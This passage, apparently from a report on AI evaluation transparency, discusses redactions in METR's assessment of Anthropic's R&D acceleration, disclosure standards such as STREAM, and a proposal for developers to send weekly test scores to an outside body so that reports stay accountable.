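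A dated report can be hard to check too. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's report on the review described earlier, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would have shown other companies how to speed up too.

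That concern is legitimate, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement for some of its main conclusions. They at least know this because METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe which evidence was missing. In the earlier report on four companies, METR could state that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions it identified. Readers can therefore give the two reports different weight. OpenAI also had to approve METR's published summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and METR disclosed this at the top of the summary.

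Common reporting standards would make dated reports easier to compare. METR staff contributed to one such standard, STREAM, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). STREAM sets out what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons.

A developer could make its weekly testing more accountable by sending each score to an outside body as soon as the test ends, along with the model version, scaffold, question set and alarm limit. The developer could keep these details confidential while they are sensitive. The outside body could then check that a later public report includes the unfavourable weeks and that nobody changed the alarm limit after seeing the score.
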